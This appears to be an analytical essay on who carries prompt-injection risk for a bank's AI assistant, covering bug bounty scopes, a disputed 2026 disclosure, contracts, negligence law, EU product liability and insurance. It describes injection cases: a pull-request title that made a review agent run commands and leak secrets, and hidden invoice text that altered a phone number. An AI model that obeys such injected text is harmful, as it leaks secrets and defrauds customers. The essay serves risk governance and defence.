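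| ETSI EN 304 223 | No | Available since December 2025 | The operator's own risk tolerance |
| Five Eyes guidance | No | Available since May 2026 | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only |
| NCSC advice | No | Available since December 2025 | Whether the system can tolerate the remaining risk |
| NIST overlays | No | Unfinished | A list of controls, with no limit on the remaining risk |
| PRA principles | As supervisory expectations, for many UK banks | Since May 2024 | The board's appetite for model risk, with independent validation |

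The fixed limits that already exist for face login and payment fraud are more precise, but they cover failures that are easier to count.

### One security process or two?

The six agencies argue that organisations should manage AI security within their existing frameworks, because AI systems are still IT systems and face many of the same threats. A bank, for example, already has ways to control access, respond to incidents and assign responsibility. Before the Drift attack, a review of the model alone would have missed the danger of stolen credentials.

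ETSI says in the introduction to its standard that AI needs particular attention because it differs from traditional software, including in its exposure to indirect prompt injection and poisoned training data. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* describes the standard as treating AI as a distinct category of technology. The agencies accept that governance designed for people doesn't always suit AI agents, and that current tests may miss critical security problems. If the bank put the assistant through its usual process unchanged, it might give prompt injection a largely meaningless severity score and repair date.

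The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because ETSI calls AI security a subset of cybersecurity and NIST's overlays add to a catalogue that agencies already use. The bank can follow both by keeping one approval process and one risk owner, while asking for extra evidence about AI components. For the assistant, that evidence would include an assessment of the worst harm an attacker controlling the model could do, and the results of adaptive attacks.

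A separate AI committee might understand the model better, but it could assume that another team had checked the ordinary code around the model. If Meta's account of the Instagram breach is right, the failure was in that code.

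## How is the accepted risk divided between model provider, deployer and customer?

A bank's risk owner can accept the risk of an AI assistant in writing, but if a fraudster deceives the assistant, customers may lose savings or personal data. The written acceptance determines who is answerable inside the bank. It doesn't bind the customers, who never agreed to it, or the model provider, which may regard the weakness as the bank's problem.

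### Which reports the providers treat as defects

Many technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A bounty's rules are a good guide to which flaws the company considers itself responsible for fixing, although it may also fix flaws that earn no reward.

OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty in March for safety problems, including some that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers prompt injection by a third party if the injected text makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least 50% of the time. For other harmful actions by an agent, the report must show "plausible and material harm". Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI explained such exclusions in a 2024 version of its older security bounty, hosted on Bugcrowd, by saying that model safety issues are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly.

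The 50% rule makes reports easy to check. If an attack works half the time, OpenAI's staff will almost never see it fail ten times in a row. At 15%, the rate at which the tester's invoice changed a phone number in the earlier example, they would see ten straight failures about one time in five. An attack with a 15% success rate is too unreliable to qualify for OpenAI's reward, but if 10,000 customers uploaded such an invoice, about 1,500 would become victims, which can be a disaster for the deployer.

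Anthropic's public bounty covers its infrastructure and code. The May 2026 version sets no minimum success rate but requires reproducible steps and a working demonstration. It excludes jailbreaks and other problems with what the model writes, and does not mention prompt injection by name. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that only leads it to describe a risk in its documentation. It also runs a *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, but researchers must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement, so deployers may learn little from the findings.

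Reports seem to conflict on whether Google's AI bug bounty covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported in October 2025 that prompt injections were out of scope. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reported that Google's examples of qualifying bugs include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends an attacker a summary of someone's email. Both can be right if Google excludes injections that only change what the model writes and accepts those that harm another person's account or data. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google explained that jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session and that it is hard to tell whether two of them are duplicates.

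Google may not pay a reward for reporting a harmful prompt injection if it already knows about the problem. Willison noted that in November 2025, Google listed data theft and code execution through injections in Antigravity, its coding tool, as "known issues" that it was working to fix. Reports of these issues were therefore ineligible for a reward.

Microsoft rates prompt injection by its consequences. An injection that steals another user's data or performs privileged actions on their behalf is rated critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and important if the victim has to click something. The bank's fake invoice would probably be rated important, because a customer has to upload it. In late 2024, Microsoft's bounty for its Copilot assistant paid only for flaws of these two severities that the researcher could reproduce on the latest version.

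| Company | Injection reports it accepts | What it declines | Proof it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hijacking a victim's agent to do harm or leak data | Jailbreaks and content problems without demonstrable harm | Success at least 50% of the time |
| Anthropic | No explicit rule, but flaws in code and infrastructure qualify | Jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements by the model | Reproducible steps and a working demonstration |
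| Google | Harm to a victim's account or data | Jailbreaks, content problems and listed known issues | A harmful effect of a listed kind |
| Microsoft | Theft of another user's data or actions on their behalf | For the Copilot bounty, anything below important | Reproduction on the latest version |

All four companies judge an injection mainly by what it achieves, which is close to Thacker's side of the argument over whether prompt injection is itself a vulnerability. For the bank, this leaves out false advice, the most serious risk in the redesigned assistant, because a message that makes the model recommend a fraudster's phone number changes only what the model writes. The bounties are also limited to the providers' own products, so a provider can reasonably send a report of a flaw in the bank's assistant to the bank.

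### A disputed report

The effect on deployers is clearest in an attack that the security engineer Aonan Guan published in April 2026 with help from two Johns Hopkins University researchers. It worked against AI agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's code-hosting service, GitHub. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, an attacker could put instructions in the title of a proposed code change, and Anthropic's agent, which reviews such changes for security flaws, would then run commands and publish the project's secret credentials.

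All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, paid $100 and stopped its agent from using one command. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the model's instructions. GitHub paid $500 but classified the problem as a known architectural limitation.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three published a security advisory or a CVE entry. Scanning tools look for CVE entries, so companies that had installed an older version might never learn that they were exposed. Guan also objected that Anthropic's agent still had more tools than a reviewer needs, so a reworded attack might work.

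On Anthropic's side of the dispute, the instructions for the tool, *Claude Code Security Review*, warn that it is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted changes. They also recommend a GitHub setting that requires a project's maintainer to approve outside contributors' changes before the agent runs. A deployer who followed this advice would have blocked an outsider's attack. The sample setup fetches the newest version of the tool each time, so companies that copied it would have received the fix without an advisory.

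The warning is fair to a company that reads it before installing the tool. It helps a company less if it had already installed the tool, since The Next Web reports that Anthropic updated its security notes after receiving Guan's report. Removing an unnecessary command is a routine fix to one version. The vendors could have announced that fix and described the lasting weakness separately, as the bank does in its own records.

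A similar dispute concerns the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic created for connecting models to tools. Researchers at OX Security found that user input could pass unchecked into commands. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol, so developers who build on it take on the risk by default.

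Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) is an opinion piece by people who had reported flaws in AI browsers and assistants. It says vendors "almost universally" told them the flaws were not the vendors' problem, and it proposes a shared responsibility model, like the lists cloud companies publish of what they secure and what their customers must secure. The risk owner could use such a list to see which risks nobody else is handling, though it wouldn't make the bank's assistant any safer.

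### What contracts leave with the deployer

Providers' usage terms put much of the remaining risk on the people who use the model. In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code made users responsible for checking proposed code and commands before approving them. Its bounty rules also make users responsible for changes the agent makes to their files in a mode that accepts edits automatically. A bank customer can't inspect an assistant's out-of-sight tool calls the way a programmer can inspect a command, so the bank has to check them.

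Standard business contracts also limit what a deployer can recover. In 2025, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's capped the provider's liability, with some exceptions, at roughly what the deployer had paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose the bank pays £400,000 a year for its model, and an attack costs £3 million. Even if the bank proves that the provider broke the contract, it could recover only about £400,000. It may be unable to prove a breach if the provider never promised to stop prompt injection.

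A large bank can negotiate for notice before the model or its fallback changes, prompt warning of new attacks, access to the filters the provider uses in its own products, and a higher liability cap for security failures. A small deployer usually has to accept the standard terms or choose another provider.

The model provider can limit what it owes the bank, but the bank can't pass the same limit on to its customers. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business must provide services to consumers with reasonable care and skill, and can't remove that duty in its contract terms.

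### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. But its answer linked to a page that ruled out claiming the reduction after the journey. Air Canada refused the claim, and Moffatt took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

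In February 2024, the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal took Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

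The Moffatt v. Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case involved no attacker. If a fraudster's text made a bank's assistant give out a false phone number, the bank could argue that it had taken reasonable care and that a criminal caused the loss. It would have a much harder time arguing that the assistant's words weren't its own. A permanent warning beside the chat might help the bank, because relying on the assistant despite the warning would be less reasonable. Air Canada's link didn't help the airline in this way, because Air Canada hadn't told Moffatt to trust the linked page over the chatbot.

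### What counts as reasonable care

The best-known test for negligence comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who decided a case in 1947 about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution when:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. When a precaution reduces the probability without eliminating it, its cost should be compared with the expected harm it prevents. In an invented example, a check on changes of phone number would cost the bank £50,000 a year and reduce the yearly chance of a £4 million fraud from 5% to 1%. The check would prevent an expected £160,000 of harm a year, so under Hand's test the bank would be negligent to leave it out. The test would not require the filter discussed earlier, which costs £60,000 and saves £40,000, although ALARP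 probably would.

English courts weigh similar factors without the arithmetic. A 1966 case known as *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* established that someone who knows of a small risk needs a good reason to ignore it. A ship had leaked oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire. The judges accepted that the chance of fire was small, but held the ship's operator liable because a reasonable engineer would have known of the risk and stopping the leak would have been easy.

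Under EU data protection law, an organisation that has been hacked must prove that its security was adequate. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this in December 2023, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency. It also held that a successful attack doesn't in itself prove that security was inadequate, and that a person's fear that criminals will misuse their data can count as harm. Under this ruling, a bank may run a system with some residual risk, provided it can show why its safeguards were appropriate.

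These rules make the deployer the easiest company to sue. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who runs the security company ImmuniWeb, similarly says in *Excuses like ‘AI did it’ don’t exist in the eyes of the law* that existing law probably makes the operator liable when an AI agent escapes during a security test and breaks into another company's systems. This is one lawyer's opinion, published on his own company's website, about a different kind of incident, but it fits the tribunal's reasoning in *Moffatt*.

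### The EU's new product liability rules

Unlike negligence law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The bank has to check each country's version, because a customer normally can't sue a company under a directive that the country hasn't yet adopted.

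The directive has several features that matter for prompt injection:

- A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the safety that people are entitled to expect, including relevant cybersecurity requirements.
- The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product. An injured customer could therefore have a claim against the model provider as well as the bank.
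- A manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm.
- A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would hardly work for prompt injection, which is widely documented.
- A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

However, the directive offers little protection to the bank's customers. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of personal files, but not purely financial loss or breaches of privacy on their own. A customer who loses £20,000 to a fraudster, or whose account balance is leaked, would have to claim under another law. The directive would matter much more for an assistant that controlled door locks or medical devices.

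The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims still depend on each country's ordinary law.

### Does the signature protect the bank?

A signed acceptance can help either side in court. The bank can use it to show that someone competent considered the risk, compared the available precautions and set a limit. A customer's lawyer can use the same document to show that the bank knew about the danger and went ahead.

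A famous precedent for the second use is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, decided on appeal in California in 1981. A passenger suffered severe burns when a Ford Pinto's fuel tank caught fire after a collision. Ford's crash tests had shown the weakness, and the repairs would have cost a few dollars per car. The court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, partly because Ford had weighed lives against profits and put off the repair.

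Jurors may punish a company for weighing the cost of a safety improvement against its benefits. The economist Kip Viscusi asked nearly 500 Americans eligible for jury service what damages they would award after reading descriptions of car accidents. They did not treat companies more favorably for having done a cost-benefit analysis before rejecting a safety improvement. They tended to award larger punitive damages when the analysis put a higher value on human life, even though a higher value should make a company more careful. These were hypothetical cases about deaths, and a British judge deciding a fraud claim without a jury might react differently.

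Keeping fewer records would be poor protection, because courts also consider what a reasonable company should have known, and governments and providers have published many warnings about prompt injection. A bank without records would also struggle to prove that its security was appropriate under data protection law.

The document is evidence against the bank if it shows that the bank counted only its own losses, or rejected a £50,000 check against £160,000 of expected harm to customers. If it shows that the bank counted customers' losses and adopted the cheap precautions, and explains why the expensive ones weren't worthwhile, it is evidence of care. In either case, it doesn't take away a customer's right to claim, because the customer didn't sign it.

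### What insurers will cover

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury or damage arising from generative AI. The US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for some professional and directors' liability policies that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. A bank whose policy has that clause could lose cover for a claim about its AI assistant even if the fault was in ordinary code rather than the model.

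Insurers worry most that one failure could produce thousands of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the industry could pay for a loss of several hundred million dollars at a single company, but not for an AI provider's mistake that caused losses at thousands of companies.

Other insurers sell cover for AI. In 2024, the cyber insurer Coalition extended its definition of a security failure to include failures caused by AI. Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy in 2025 that covers AI performing worse than expected. It might pay, for instance, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. A policy like this suits accidental errors better than attacks. If an injection caused 1,500 harmful answers in a million conversations, accuracy would fall by only 0.15 percentage points, and the policy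 might not pay.

Insurance is most useful as a security standard when the insurer checks specific safeguards. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links its cover to a standard called AIUC-1, which includes outside tests of how an agent resists attacks. These tests share the difficulties of measuring attack success rates. An insurer could more easily check that ordinary code caps refunds at £5,000 a day, and could calculate its largest payout from that limit.

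The bank must also describe its safeguards accurately to its insurer. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, International Control Services, had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication. The two companies agreed to cancel the policy. A bank could face a similar dispute if it told its insurer that staff approve every large refund, but staff approve the refunds without checking them.

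### What customers should be told, allowed to refuse or repaid

ETSI's voluntary standard already calls for operators to disclose unresolved threats, and some customers would behave differently if they knew about these threats. Two objections to warning customers are that few people read warnings and that a bank may later use the warning to blame the victim. A short warning beside the chat would be more useful than a paragraph about language models in the terms and conditions.

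Warning the customer also doesn't mean the customer should bear the loss. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Here that is the bank, because it can verify every change of phone number, whereas a customer can't see white text on a white invoice.

Giving customers the right to refuse the assistant takes more than letting them ignore it. A customer who never opens the chat is still at risk if a thief with a stolen password can use the assistant on the customer's account. A real right to refuse would require switching off the assistant's abilities for that account in ordinary code. Staff would also have to help nearly as quickly as the assistant does, so that customers who refuse it don't face much longer waits.

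British rules already make the bank bear many fraud losses. If a fraudster takes over an account and makes payments, the bank must normally refund the customer by the end of the next business day, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Since October 2024, banks have also had to repay most customers who are tricked into sending money to a fraudster within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. A customer who follows the assistant's false advice could therefore often recover the money without proving that the assistant was at fault. The rules don't cover payments abroad, cash handed to a fraudster or the harm from leaked data.

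The bank could fill some of these gaps by promising to repay any financial loss its assistant causes, regardless of fault. This might make customers careless or encourage false claims, but the existing rules limit that danger by letting banks deduct up to £100 from a claim and refuse customers who were grossly negligent, with exceptions for vulnerable people. The promise would also bring customers' losses into the bank's own accounts, so the project team couldn't leave them out of the calculation. But payment can't undo the leak of an address, so there is a stronger case for preventing leaks than for compensating customers afterwards.

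If the bank pays for all the losses, the model provider has less reason to make its model harder to deceive. Competition gives the provider some incentive if deployers compare models on security as well as price. Sharing the losses would give it another. Under the 2024 rules, the bank that sends a fraudulent payment and the bank that receives it each pay half of the refund. A bank and a model provider could agree on a similar split for losses from prompt injection, though the provider would probably want a say in which abilities the bank gives the assistant.
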